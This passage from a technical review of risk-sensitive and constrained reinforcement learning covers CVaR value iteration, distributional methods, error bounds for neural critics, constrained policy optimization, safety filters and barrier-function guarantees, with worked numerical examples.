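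(T̄U)(s, z) = maxₐ { r̃ + γ E[U(s′, (r + z)/γ)] }, where r̃ = min(0, z + r) − min(0, z).

The new reward r̃ depends on z but not on U, so it cancels in the contraction proof. The operator contracts by γ on all bounded functions, and the correct U is its only fixed point among them. Starting from U = 0 now works, because it corresponds to V = min(0, z). In the example above, U at z = −10 goes from 0 to −1, −1.5 and −1.75, and converges to −2.

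The redistributed reward is zero if z is positive both before and after the step, and equals the ordinary reward if z is negative both times. If z changes sign, only the part of the reward below the threshold counts. Muni and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.5 and z = 0 at the start:

| Step | Reward r | z before the step | Redistributed reward r̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
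| 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The discounted rewards add up to 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. The redistributed rewards also add up to −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, the correct result for a threshold of 0. Under Bäuerle and Ott's operator, all four rewards would be zero.

Once value iteration has found U, the best CVaR from a starting state s₀ is

max over z of { (U(s₀, z) + min(0, z))/α − z }.

### Rounding the threshold

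The threshold variable z is continuous, so a computer has to round it. It can safely replace values beyond ±r_max/(1 − γ) with the nearest limit, because U is constant outside that range. Within the range, Muni and colleagues use a grid with spacing Δ and run the iteration with z always rounded down or always rounded up. If rewards are never positive, rounding down gives a lower bound on U and rounding up gives an upper bound. Subtracting a constant from every reward meets this condition without changing which policy is best.

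Both versions contract by γ, and each bound is within γΔ/(1 − γ) of the correct U. The resulting error in the CVaR is at most

γΔ / (α(1 − γ)).

The policy from the lower version also has a true CVaR at least as high as the computed value. The risk-level recursion cannot guarantee this, because its errors are always overestimates.

The error bound grows as α shrinks. Muni and colleagues used γ = 0.9 and 5,000 values of z between −110 and 110 in their experiments, so the spacing was about 0.044. The bound is then 0.4 at α = 1, 4 at α = 0.1, and 40 at α = 0.01. Since every return lies between −100 and 0, a bound of 40 gives little information. Reducing it to 1 at α = 0.01 would require about 40 times as many grid values.

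Muni and colleagues also present a Q-learning version for unknown transition probabilities. Because the change in z depends only on the reward, one observed step can update the estimates for every z on the grid. If the step sizes are suitable and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the values for the rounded problem.

### Experiments with the repaired operator

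The test environment was a grid of 20 squares, where a robot had to reach a goal without wasting fuel. Each ordinary step cost 1 and each step in a crater cost 10. The robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.75. Muni and colleagues ran value iteration and Q-learning ten times each, then tested the policy for each risk level on 10,000 simulated runs.

At lower values of α, the robot more often took a longer route around the craters, so it entered them less often and had fewer very bad runs. At small α, both methods achieved a higher CVaR than a policy trained for the ordinary average. The two methods agreed closely except at α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes and Q-learning's results varied more between training runs. The upper and lower bounds moved closer together as the grid became finer, which suggests that the actual rounding error is much smaller than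 the guarantee at low α.

These results confirm that the method works on a small problem with a known answer. They include no comparison with other CVaR methods, and Muni and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. The objective also discounts later costs, so a policy can have a good CVaR and still enter craters late in a run.

Ju-Hyun Kim and Seungki Min proposed another approach in 2026. According to Muni and colleagues, it recovers a Bellman-style recursion for static CVaR by learning two functions, one for the probability of ending in the worst α share of outcomes and one for the value of those outcomes. The method applies only to processes with a fixed number of steps.

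## Does learning the whole distribution of returns solve the problem?

Distributional reinforcement learning stores the full distribution of future returns for each state and action, not just the mean. A user can then compute the CVaR of any fixed policy directly. But the distribution of future returns alone is not enough to choose an action, because the best action for static CVaR can depend on rewards already collected. Dynamic programming on distributions can handle static CVaR once the state also includes the return so far.

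### Evaluating a fixed policy

Let Z(s, a) be the random return after taking action a in state s. For a fixed policy, the distributional Bellman operator replaces the distribution of Z(s, a) with that of

R + γZ(S′, A′),

where R is the reward, S′ the next state and A′ the policy's action there.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average gap between outcomes of the same rank when each distribution's outcomes are ordered from worst to best. For example, one action might return 9 for certain, while another returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The gap is 9 for the worst tenth of outcomes and 1 for the rest, so the distance is 1.8. The distance between two sets of estimates is the largest such distance over all states and actions.

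*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) proves that the operator for a fixed policy contracts by γ in this distance. The reward cancels as in the ordinary proof, but the result depends on the choice of distance. The operator does not contract in total variation, which compares the probabilities of individual outcomes. A sure return of 0 and a sure return of 1 are as far apart as possible in total variation, and they stay that far apart when discounting by γ = 0.9 reduces the 1 to 0.9.

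The CVaRs of two return distributions at level α differ by at most 1/α times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. Repeated evaluation therefore gives the correct static CVaR of a fixed policy at every level at once.

### Tied actions

When the operator also selects A′, the simplest rule is to take the action with the highest mean return. The mean returns then follow the ordinary Bellman operator and converge, but the return distributions may not.

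In Bellemare and colleagues' example, state s₁ leads to s₂ without reward or discounting. In s₂, action a₁ gives a reward of 0, while a₂ gives 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability. Let ε = 0.01, so a₂ is optimal. Suppose an estimate is correct except that both outcomes of a₂ are 0.02 too low. The mean of a₂ is then −0.01, so the operator chooses a₁ and assigns s₁ a sure return of 0. The true return from s₁ is 1.01 or −0.99, which is a distance of 1 from that estimate. The error has grown fiftyfold, and a smaller ε would make the factor larger.

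If ε = 0, the two actions tie. Suppose the operator breaks the tie by choosing a₂ when its current estimate for s₁ is a return of 0 with certainty, and a₁ otherwise. The estimate then alternates forever between a certain return of 0 and a return of 1 or −1 with equal probability, so this operator has no fixed point. Breaking ties by a fixed order of preference gives a unique fixed point again.

The alternation is harmless if only the mean matters, because the mean is always 0. But the CVaR at α = 0.5 alternates between 0 and −1. Bellemare and colleagues left open whether this instability arises in practice. Their agent learned distributions but chose actions by their mean returns. Its median score on 57 Atari games was 178% of human level, compared with 79% for a similar agent that learned only means.

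### Choosing the action with the best CVaR

Once a system has learned the distributions, an obvious way to make it cautious is to have it choose the action with the highest CVaR in each state. Will Dabney and colleagues proposed this greedy rule in 2018. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) combines it with an operator that shifts probability towards good outcomes to encourage exploration. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes a similar rule in actor-critic methods.

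*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) proves that the greedy rule can fail for both static and nested CVaR. Its example for static CVaR amounts to a coin game. Heads gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. After tails, the player can take a sure 0.1 or toss again for 1 or nothing. Let α = 0.4.

After tails, the worst 40% of outcomes of a second toss are all 0, so the greedy rule takes 0.1. The whole game returns 0.1 or 1 with equal probability, and its CVaR is 0.1. A player who always tosses again after tails gets 0 with probability ¼ and 1 otherwise. The worst 40% of outcomes now include some 1s, so the CVaR is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.4 = 0.375.

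In the example for nested CVaR, the player chooses at the start between a sure 0.1 and a version of the game where the second toss is compulsory. The greedy rule selects the game because its CVaR is 0.375. But each toss on its own has a CVaR of 0, so the game's nested CVaR is 0 and the sure payment is better.

In each example, the greedy rule is still optimal for the other objective. Combining them gives a process where it is optimal for neither. Let the player choose between the compulsory game and the optional one, with a bonus of 0.05 for choosing the optional game:

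| Plan | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory second toss | 0.375 | 0 |
| Optional game, take 0.1 after tails | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Optional game, toss again after tails | 0.425 | 0.05 |

An agent following the greedy rule would take the 0.1 after tails, so it values the optional game at 0.15 and chooses the compulsory one. The third plan has the best static CVaR, and the second plan has the best nested CVaR.

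### Correcting the rule with a threshold

Lim and Malik's correction keeps track of a threshold η, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR:

1. At the start, choose the action with the best CVaR and set η to the α-quantile of its return.
2. After a reward of r, replace η with (η − r)/γ.
3. In the new state, choose the action with the smallest expected shortfall below η.

If the learned distribution for the coin game is the optimal one, its 0.4-quantile is 1. After tails, the threshold is still 1. The sure payment falls short of it by 0.9, and the second toss falls short by 0.5 on average, so the rule correctly selects the second toss.

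The method still stores only one return distribution for each state and action, although the best action to take next may depend on the threshold. Lim and Malik therefore assume that there is a unique optimal policy and that it depends only on the current state. Under a further condition on the thresholds, that policy's return distribution is a fixed point of their operator. They do not establish whether the iteration converges to it.

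*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) also objects that the threshold comes from a learned distribution, which may be wrong. In the coin game, for example, if the learned policy takes the 0.1, the threshold is the game's 0.4-quantile, 0.1. The sure payment has no shortfall below that threshold, while a second toss has an expected shortfall of 0.05. The rule therefore keeps taking the 0.1, and the learned distribution never changes.

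The correction did improve results in Lim and Malik's experiments. One task had three steps, each with a choice between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. At α = 0.7, the best fixed plan takes the riskier reward every time, because independent risks partly cancel. The greedy rule takes the safer reward at the last step because it ignores earlier rewards. The corrected rule did better at every level of α tested. It also did better in an option-trading task based on ten stocks, and on the Atari game Asterix, where the greedy rule had a lower CVaR than a policy trained only for the mean.

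### Adding the return so far to the state

Learning the whole distribution of returns does not by itself enlarge the set of objectives that dynamic programming can optimise. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result that, in undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps, distributional methods can optimise only exponential utilities if the state is not augmented. Ordinary dynamic programming can already handle these utilities.

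Ávila Pires and colleagues add a number c to the state, which they call stock and update in the same way as the variable z in Bäuerle and Ott's method. For every pair (s, c), their value iteration stores the distribution of the future return G. It then chooses the action that maximises K(c + G), where K is the user's objective. They require three properties of K:

- Indifference to mixtures: if one set of distributions is at least as good as another from every starting point, it is also at least as good when the starting point is random.
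- Indifference to discounting: multiplying two returns by γ does not reverse their ranking.
- Lipschitz continuity: K changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. Only discounted problems without a fixed end need this.

The greedy rule fails because CVaR does not meet the first condition. In the coin game, the sure payment has the better CVaR after tails, and there is no choice to make after heads. Yet before the first toss, the plan to toss again after tails has the better CVaR. The method therefore maximises E[min(0, c + G)], the negative of the expected amount by which c + G falls below zero, which meets all three conditions. A search over the initial stock then gives the best CVaR.

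After n sweeps, the objective is within LγⁿD of the optimum, where D is the largest Wasserstein distance between the initial return distributions and those of any policy. For the expected shortfall, L = 1. If returns lie between −10 and 0 and γ = 0.9, starting from a certain return of 0 brings the error below 0.01 in 66 sweeps. Starting from zero is safe here, unlike in the scalar method, because the iteration stores only the future return and adds the stock when it compares actions.

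The guarantee covers the value of the objective, but the distributions may keep alternating between ties. This is harmless here because the tied distributions are equally good by the user's measure.

| Objective | Fixed number of steps | No fixed end, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Yes | Yes |
| Expected absolute distance from a target | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR, through expected shortfall | Yes | Yes |
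| Expected squared distance from a target | Yes | No guarantee |
| Probability of exceeding a threshold | Yes | No guarantee |
| Probability of exceeding it by a fixed margin | Only without discounting | No guarantee |

Ávila Pires and colleagues show how the fifth objective can fail. Suppose an agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or collect a reward of 1 and stop. It wants to maximise the probability that its discounted return is above 0. Waiting one more step before collecting still gives a positive return, so waiting and collecting always tie. A policy that breaks the tie by waiting never collects anything, even if the iteration starts from the optimal distribution.

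The first two conditions are necessary in the sense that if an objective violates either one, some process has a greedy policy that is not optimal. It is unknown whether the third is necessary. It is also unknown whether, in discounted problems without a fixed end, the method can optimise anything other than an expected utility, meaning the average of some function of the return.

### Using the distribution itself as the state

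Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025), in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*, remove the first two conditions by planning for all possible runs at once. Their state is the joint distribution F of the original state and the reward so far. An action is a complete rule π, which gives action probabilities for every combination of the two. Each rule turns F into exactly one new distribution, T^π(F), so the planning problem has no randomness left:

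J_n(F) = max over π of J_{n+1}(T^π(F)).

At the last step, J is the user's objective. In the coin game, the distribution after the first toss is half "finished with 1" and half "waiting with 0". The recursion compares the CVaR of the whole game under each rule, which is 0.375 for tossing again and 0.1 otherwise, and correctly selects tossing again.

For a fixed number of steps, the method finds an optimal policy for any objective that is upper semicontinuous, which means that its value can jump up at a limit but not down. The policy depends only on the time, the current state and the reward so far.

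This makes the planning problem much larger. After ten undiscounted steps, the engine can have 66 different reward totals, so the new state consists of 132 probabilities, and the recursion has to cover every possible combination of those probabilities. The problem is much smaller for some objectives. Bäuerle and colleagues show that maximising the probability of reaching a threshold requires only one number for each state and reward total.

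For discounted problems without a fixed end, they prove that an optimal policy exists if the objective is Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance, and that the optimal value of the problem cut off after a fixed number of steps approaches the full optimal value as that number grows. An optimal policy may have to keep changing over time. Suppose the agent chooses a reward of ½ or 0 at each step, with γ = ½, and aims for a return of exactly √2/2. Its choices must follow the binary digits of √2/2, which are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, … and never settle into a repeating pattern.

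Exact distributions also take a lot of memory to store. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible rewards per step, 30 steps can give over a billion possible returns. Practical algorithms therefore keep a fixed number of values, such as the 51 possible returns in Bellemare and colleagues' agent or the 100 quantiles in Lim and Malik's, and approximate the distribution after every update.

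### Weighted averages of CVaR levels

CVaR at a single level α depends only on the worst α share of returns. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels. For the gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, equal weights on the mean and on CVaR at level 0.2 give ½ × 9 + ½ × 5 = 7.

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, extend the threshold method to these measures. With weights wᵢ on levels αᵢ, there is one threshold qᵢ per level, and a return of z has the score

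h(z) = Σ wᵢ { qᵢ + min(0, z − qᵢ)/αᵢ }.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It holds h fixed and runs distributional value iteration to maximise the expected score, then resets each qᵢ to the αᵢ-quantile of the return under the new policy. The state includes the return so far and the current power of γ, because h generally fails the condition of indifference to discounting.

For fixed h, Moghimi and Ku prove that the policy after k sweeps is within

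γᵏ⁺¹ G_max Σ wᵢ/αᵢ

of the best expected score from the start, where returns lie between 0 and G_max. With the weights above, γ = 0.9 and G_max = 10, this is below 0.1 after 54 sweeps.

The guarantee for the full algorithm is weaker. Each round does at least as well as the one before, so the values converge, but they may stop below the best achievable value. This can happen in the coin game with all the weight on level 0.4. If the first policy takes the 0.1, its threshold is 0.1, and the best policy for that threshold is to take the 0.1 again. The algorithm therefore stays at 0.1, although 0.375 is possible. With a single level, a user can avoid this by trying many thresholds. With several levels, the user has to search combinations of thresholds, and the computation needed grows quickly with the number of levels.

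Moghimi and Ku report that their algorithm outperformed risk-neutral and other risk-sensitive distributional methods in various settings. They use the decomposition behind the risk-level recursion only to explain how risk levels change under a finished policy.

### Policy gradients find local solutions

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that improves the objective fastest. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Yu, Xiao and Ying, 2024) derives a formula for how the whole return distribution changes with the parameters, and uses it to calculate the gradient of static CVaR. In each round, the algorithm evaluates the current policy with the distributional operator, which is a contraction, and then takes one gradient step.

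A version with a fixed set of possible returns provably reaches an ε-stationary point in finite time, even if the evaluation is inexact. At such a point the gradient is smaller than ε, so small changes to the policy make little difference, but the policy need not be globally optimal. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) likewise describes earlier policy-gradient methods for CVaR as finding local solutions.

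Suppose that after tails in the coin game, the policy tosses again with probability q. At α = 0.4, the CVaR is 0.1 − 0.0625q for q up to 0.4, and 0.5q − 0.125 above that. It falls from 0.1 at q = 0 to 0.075 at q = 0.4, then rises to 0.375 at q = 1. A gradient method that starts with q below 0.4 moves towards q = 0, the worse of the two local optima.

In a test where an agent walks beside a cliff, Yu and colleagues' method needed far fewer iterations and samples than an earlier policy-gradient method. However, the method searches only policies that depend on the current state, so it can miss an optimal policy that depends on past rewards. According to Muni and colleagues, most policy-gradient methods for CVaR restrict their search in the same way.

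## What guarantees remain when neural networks approximate the values?

When a neural network stores the values, value iteration no longer reaches the exact fixed point, and sometimes it doesn't converge at all. If the fitting error stays below a known size in every sweep, the final error is also bounded, but at common discount factors this bound is usually too large to show that a policy meets a cost limit. Methods that check safety without relying on the accuracy of learned values give more useful guarantees.

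### How fitting can undo a contraction

A neural network can only approximate the output of the Bellman operator, which a table can store exactly. Each sweep applies the operator at a sample of states, then fits the network to the results. The operator shrinks sup-norm distances by a factor of γ, but the fit can expand them by more than the operator shrinks them.

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a small example in 1996. There are two states and no rewards, and both states lead to state 2, so the correct values are 0. The approximation has a single parameter w, and assigns the value w to state 1 and 2w to state 2. The Bellman operator gives both states the new value 2γw. Least squares then picks the w′ that minimises

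(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)²,

which is w′ = 1.2γw. At γ = 0.9, w grows by 8% per sweep, so an initial error of 1 grows to 10 after 30 sweeps. The iteration converges only if γ is below 5/6.

The expansion comes from the least-squares projection, which turns the targets (1, 1) into (0.6, 1.2) and raises the sup norm from 1 to 1.2. Least squares never increases root-mean-square distances, but the Bellman operator can. At γ = 0.9, it turns (0, 1) into (0.9, 0.9), which raises the root mean square from 0.71 to 0.9.

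If every fitted value is a weighted average of the targets, the fit cannot expand sup-norm distances, for the same reason that an expectation cannot. Rounding to a grid is a fit of this kind, so Muni and colleagues' rounded operator still contracts. Neural networks generally don't have this property.

For a fixed policy, another remedy is to weight the squared errors by how often the policy visits each state. In the example, the process spends nearly all its time in state 2, and at γ = 0.9 the iteration converges if state 2 has more than two-thirds of the weight. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy later proved convergence for linear approximations trained on data from the policy. Their proof does not extend to general networks or to an operator that also optimizes over actions.

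### The standard error bounds

Suppose that the fitted values are within ε of the operator's output in every state and every sweep. The contraction then gives

‖Vₖ₊₁ − V*‖ ≤ ε + γ‖Vₖ − V*‖.

Adding up the errors from all sweeps gives ε + γε + γ²ε + …, so the values eventually come within ε/(1 − γ) of V*. As in exact value iteration, acting on values with an error of e can lose up to 2γe/(1 − γ). The greedy policy, which picks the best action according to the fitted values, can therefore lose up to

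2γε / (1 − γ)².

The table shows both bounds for ε = 0.1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's loss cannot exceed the value in the last column.

| γ | Error in the values | Loss of the greedy policy | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1,980 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 199,800 | 1,000 |

The bound on the policy gives no information in any of these rows. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 at γ = 0.99, ε would have to be about 0.00005.

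The bound on the values is tight under its assumption. If a process has one state and every fit is too high by ε, the final value is too high by exactly ε/(1 − γ). Errors of varying sign may partly cancel, but the assumption doesn't guarantee this.

It is also hard to know ε for a neural network. Training reduces the average error on the sampled states, but the bounds depend on the largest error over all states. Rémi Munos derived versions for average errors, but they include a factor for how much more often later policies may visit a state than it appears in the training data. This factor can be very large if the data contain few dangerous states. A fixed ε also does not always exist. In the two-state example, the fitting error is 0.72w at γ = 0.9, so it grows with the values.

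### A cost critic and a limit of 25

The same argument applies to a cost critic, which estimates the expected future cost of the current policy. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1 per sweep, its estimate may be wrong by 10. Under a limit of 25, a policy with an estimated cost of 25 could have a true cost of 35. To be sure of meeting the limit, the user would have to require an estimate of at most 15. The true cost might then be as low as 5, in which case the policy would give up considerable reward.

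Suppose instead that 25 is a limit on the undiscounted cost of a 1,000-step episode. If that cost is spread evenly, it is 0.025 per step, which gives a discounted total of 2.5. The possible error of 10 is four times that total.

Optimisation also tends to select policies whose costs the critic underestimates. Suppose that ten candidate policies each have a true cost of 26 against a limit of 25, and that the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability that at least one candidate appears to meet the limit is 82%, although all ten violate it. Carrara and colleagues also attributed the car's exceeding its budget of 0 under Budgeted Fitted-Q to low cost estimates.

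### Constrained Policy Optimization

A critic's errors matter less if it only predicts the effect of a small change. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, a method that measures the current policy's cost from recent episodes, then uses learned values to predict how a slightly different policy would change that cost. Among nearby policies whose predicted cost is within the limit, CPO picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

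Even with exact values, CPO's prediction of the new policy's cost has an error, because it uses the states that the old policy visits. Suppose a robot enters a corridor with probability 0.1 and, once there, takes a risky action with probability 0.1. The action has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 0.01. If both probabilities rise to 0.2, the true expected cost rises to 0.04. CPO would predict 0.03, because it adds the effect of each change on its own and misses the extra 0.01 that comes from making both together.

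Achiam and colleagues bound this error. After each update, the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

As before, d is the cost limit and γ is the discount factor. The other two symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the largest permitted difference between the old and new action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged over the states that the old policy visits.
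- ε_C measures how much the new policy's choice of action can matter in a single state. For each state, take one action from the new policy, then follow the old one, and compare the expected total cost with that of following the old policy throughout. ε_C is the largest such difference, up or down, over all states.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1, the possible excess is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the possible excess to 1 while ε_C stays at 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹. That estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because ε_C usually shrinks as the policies become more alike.

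The bound does not grow with the number of updates, since each update starts from the current policy's actual cost. Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update that would never violate the cost limit if it started from a policy within it. This update adds a penalty to the predicted cost for changing the policy. They did not use it because the penalty is so large at high discount factors that learning would be very slow.

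The theorem covers an exact solution of the update problem with exact costs and values. The program that Achiam and colleagues ran adds several approximations:

- It estimates costs, values and gradients from a limited number of episodes.
- It replaces the predicted reward and cost with straight-line approximations, and the divergence with a quadratic one.
- It solves the resulting linear equations approximately.
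- It shortens the step until the estimated cost satisfies the limit, which the true cost may still exceed.
- If no nearby policy appears to satisfy the limit, it takes a step that only reduces cost. The theorem does not cover this step.

To compensate, Achiam and colleagues usually applied the limit to a larger cost, which added a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. In their simulated robot tasks, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, far below what the worst-case bound allows. Without the added estimate, it still came close to meeting the original limit. The theorem does not explain these results, which are evidence only about those tasks.

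### Theorems for parametrised policies

Recent theorems account for sampling and approximation errors. Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, study constraints on the long-run average cost per step. In their primal-dual method, a neural network can represent the policy, but the critic must be a weighted sum of fixed features.

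After T steps of experience, the average expected violation over all the policies produced during training is at most of order

√ε_bias + √ε_app + 1/√T,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε_app is the critic's unavoidable mean squared error, and ε_bias measures how well the policy class can represent the improvements that the method needs. The same bound applies to the loss of reward.

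More data reduces only the last term. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step. If the constants were 1, keeping the last term below a tenth of this limit would take 160,000 steps, which is feasible. But an ε_app of 0.01 would contribute 0.1 per step, four times the limit, however long training lasted. Xu and colleagues expect both approximation terms to be negligible with good features and a rich policy class, but do not prove this for any particular network.

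Several of the assumptions are restrictive:

- Under every policy, the process must be able to get from any state to any other. The engine example fails this test, because a worn engine stays worn if the owner never replaces it. A crash that permanently disables a robot also fails it.
- Some policy must satisfy the limit with room to spare, as in Slater's condition.
- The critic's features must be independent enough for its updates to converge.
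- Every change in the policy's parameters must change its behaviour by at least some minimum amount. Networks often have redundant parameters that violate this. With ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into 0 and leave positive ones unchanged, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the policy the same.

The last assumption also rules out policies that come arbitrarily close to never taking some action, at least when they store a separate set of probabilities for each state. But safety may require avoiding an action completely.

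The stated rate also requires knowing the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the process. If the mixing time is unknown, Xu and colleagues prove a rate of 1/T^(0.5 − e) for any small e > 0, provided T is at least of order (mixing time)^(2/e). With a mixing time of 100 and e = 0.1, T must be at least of order 10⁴⁰ steps.

### What changes with a neural critic

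Naskar and Aggarwal (July 2026) proved the 1/√T rate for a neural critic in *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*, again with the two approximation terms. The best earlier rate for a neural critic in this setting was 1/T^(1/4), so halving the part of the error that shrinks with T now takes 4 times as much data instead of 16 times. The new method also doesn't require knowing the mixing time.

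Training a neural critic long enough to remove its bias after every policy update would take too much computation. Naskar and Aggarwal therefore choose the length of each training run at random. Most runs are short, because each doubling of the length halves its probability. The algorithm gives the corrections from longer runs proportionally more weight, so the estimate is the same on average as if every run had the maximum length. If the maximum is 1,024 times the shortest length, the average run is only about 10 times the shortest.

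The proof keeps the critic's weights close to their random initial values. There, a very wide network is almost linear in its weights, so the analysis can treat the initial gradients as fixed features. ε_app then measures the error of this linear approximation, not of the best values the full network could represent. In practice, training often moves the weights far from their initial values and the network learns new features, which the theorem does not cover.

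The required width also grows in proportion to T. With a million steps of experience and a proportionality constant of 1, each hidden layer would have a million units, and connecting two such layers would take 10¹² weights. The sample count in the theorem excludes the computation and memory the network needs. The theorem shows that a neural critic can, in principle, achieve the same rate as a linear one, but it does not describe the networks people usually train.

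### Average violation, expected cost and single episodes

Both theorems bound only the constraint violation averaged over all the policies from training, so the final policy may still exceed the limit by a wide margin, as with basic Lagrangian methods. Lu and colleagues bound the final policy's violation, but only for finitely many states and exactly known values.

Even a final policy with an expected cost of 25 can have episodes with costs far above 25. The table shows what each kind of guarantee still allows when the cost limit is 25.

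| What stays within the limit | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| Average expected cost of all policies from training | The final policy has an expected cost of 50 |
| Expected cost of the final policy | One episode in ten costs 250 |
| Cost of 95% of the final policy's episodes | One episode in twenty costs 1,000 |

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to limit the probability that a single episode costs too much. They use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds this probability for any distribution with a given mean and variance. The limit ℓ is exceeded with probability at most p if

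mean cost ≤ ℓ − standard deviation × √(1/p − 1).

With ℓ = 25, p = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 5, the mean must be at most 3.2. If the costs were known to follow a normal distribution, the mean could be as high as 16.8. The inequality gives a lower limit because it covers every shape of distribution. The lower limit also leaves some room for errors in the estimated mean and variance.

Tangri and Calliess derive a worst-case violation bound for each update, similar to the one for CPO. They point out that both bounds loosen in the same way when γ approaches 1, and that neither accounts for errors in estimating values and costs.

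For some tasks, even a limit on the cost of each episode is too weak. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a robot arm that can suffer permanent damage if it exceeds its torque limit once, so the limit must hold at every step. They note that learning to satisfy such a limit is hard, so developers often enforce it with a separate safety filter.

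### Safety by construction

A safety filter can check each action before the system takes it. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 45 metres from a wall, it may continue for another 0.1 seconds, because it will then still have 43 metres. At 41 metres it must brake, because waiting another 0.1 seconds would leave only 39. A filter that enforces this rule keeps the car safe whatever the learned policy proposes.

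Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to more complicated systems. Their June 2026 method has three parts:

1. A small set of states where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe forever. In the car example, this would be standing still.
2. A learned backup policy that tries to bring the system into that set within a fixed time, like the emergency braking.
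3. A filter that simulates the backup policy from the current state and replaces the proposed action with the closest one that keeps a safe return possible.

The backup policy learns from a value of βᴺ for reaching the small set safely in N steps and 0 for failing, where β is a discount factor below 1. An inaccurate critic does not make the system unsafe, because the filter checks the backup policy by simulation. A poor backup policy only shrinks the set of states from which the system can recover, which restricts the main policy and may reduce its reward.

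In one test, a simulated four-rotor drone had to follow a vertical loop that rose above a 3-metre ceiling. The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. This reduced the average position error from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. Yun and colleagues trained ten policies and ran each for 1,000 episodes without a violation. When they removed the filter after training, the drone exceeded the ceiling in every episode. Adding a filter only after training restored safety, but tracking errors were 41–45% larger than when the policy had trained with the filter.

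The guarantee holds even if training has not converged, but it requires an accurate model. The system must have known, deterministic dynamics, start in a state from which the backup policy can recover, and respond quickly enough to each new action. In the example, if a wet road limited the car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car would need 50 metres to stop and the filter would act too late. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, camera-based constraints and physical robots to future work.

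### Bounding the probability of failure

If the dynamics are random, absolute safety may be impossible. A barrier function can still bound the probability of failure. It assigns a nonnegative number B(s) to every state such that:

- B is at most η in the starting state.
- B is at least ν in every unsafe state, with ν > η.
- B rises by at most c per step in expectation, from every state.

Harold Kushner proved in 1967 that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

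(η + cT) / ν.

The expected value of B can rise by at most cT over T steps, so B is unlikely to reach ν. With η = 0.02, c = 0.0001 and ν = 1, the probability that it does is at most 0.12 over 1,000 steps. Over 10,000 steps the bound is 1.02, which gives no information.

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn a barrier function B from data when the dynamics are unknown. They estimate the expected next value of B with a kernel method, which averages recorded transitions and gives more weight to similar states and actions. They then add an allowance for estimation error to c. The allowance is proportional to 1/√N for N independent samples. At 95% confidence with 10,000 samples, it is about 0.034 times a bound on the size of B. Because the allowance counts at every step, even a small one can make the safety bound uninformative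 over a long run.

Across seven simulated tasks, Majumdar and colleagues report guaranteed safety probabilities from 0.572 for a car climbing a hill to 0.972 for balancing a pole. These guarantees apply to the trained policies, not to training, which included 105,113 violations in a task with a four-legged robot. They also assume that the unknown dynamics belong to a particular class of smooth functions, which data alone cannot confirm.

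Another problem is that the published formula for c takes the minimum over states. Kushner's theorem requires the expected rise in B to be at most c from every state, so c must be at least the maximum over states. If the program follows the published formula, the reported probabilities may not be valid lower bounds.

### Testing after training

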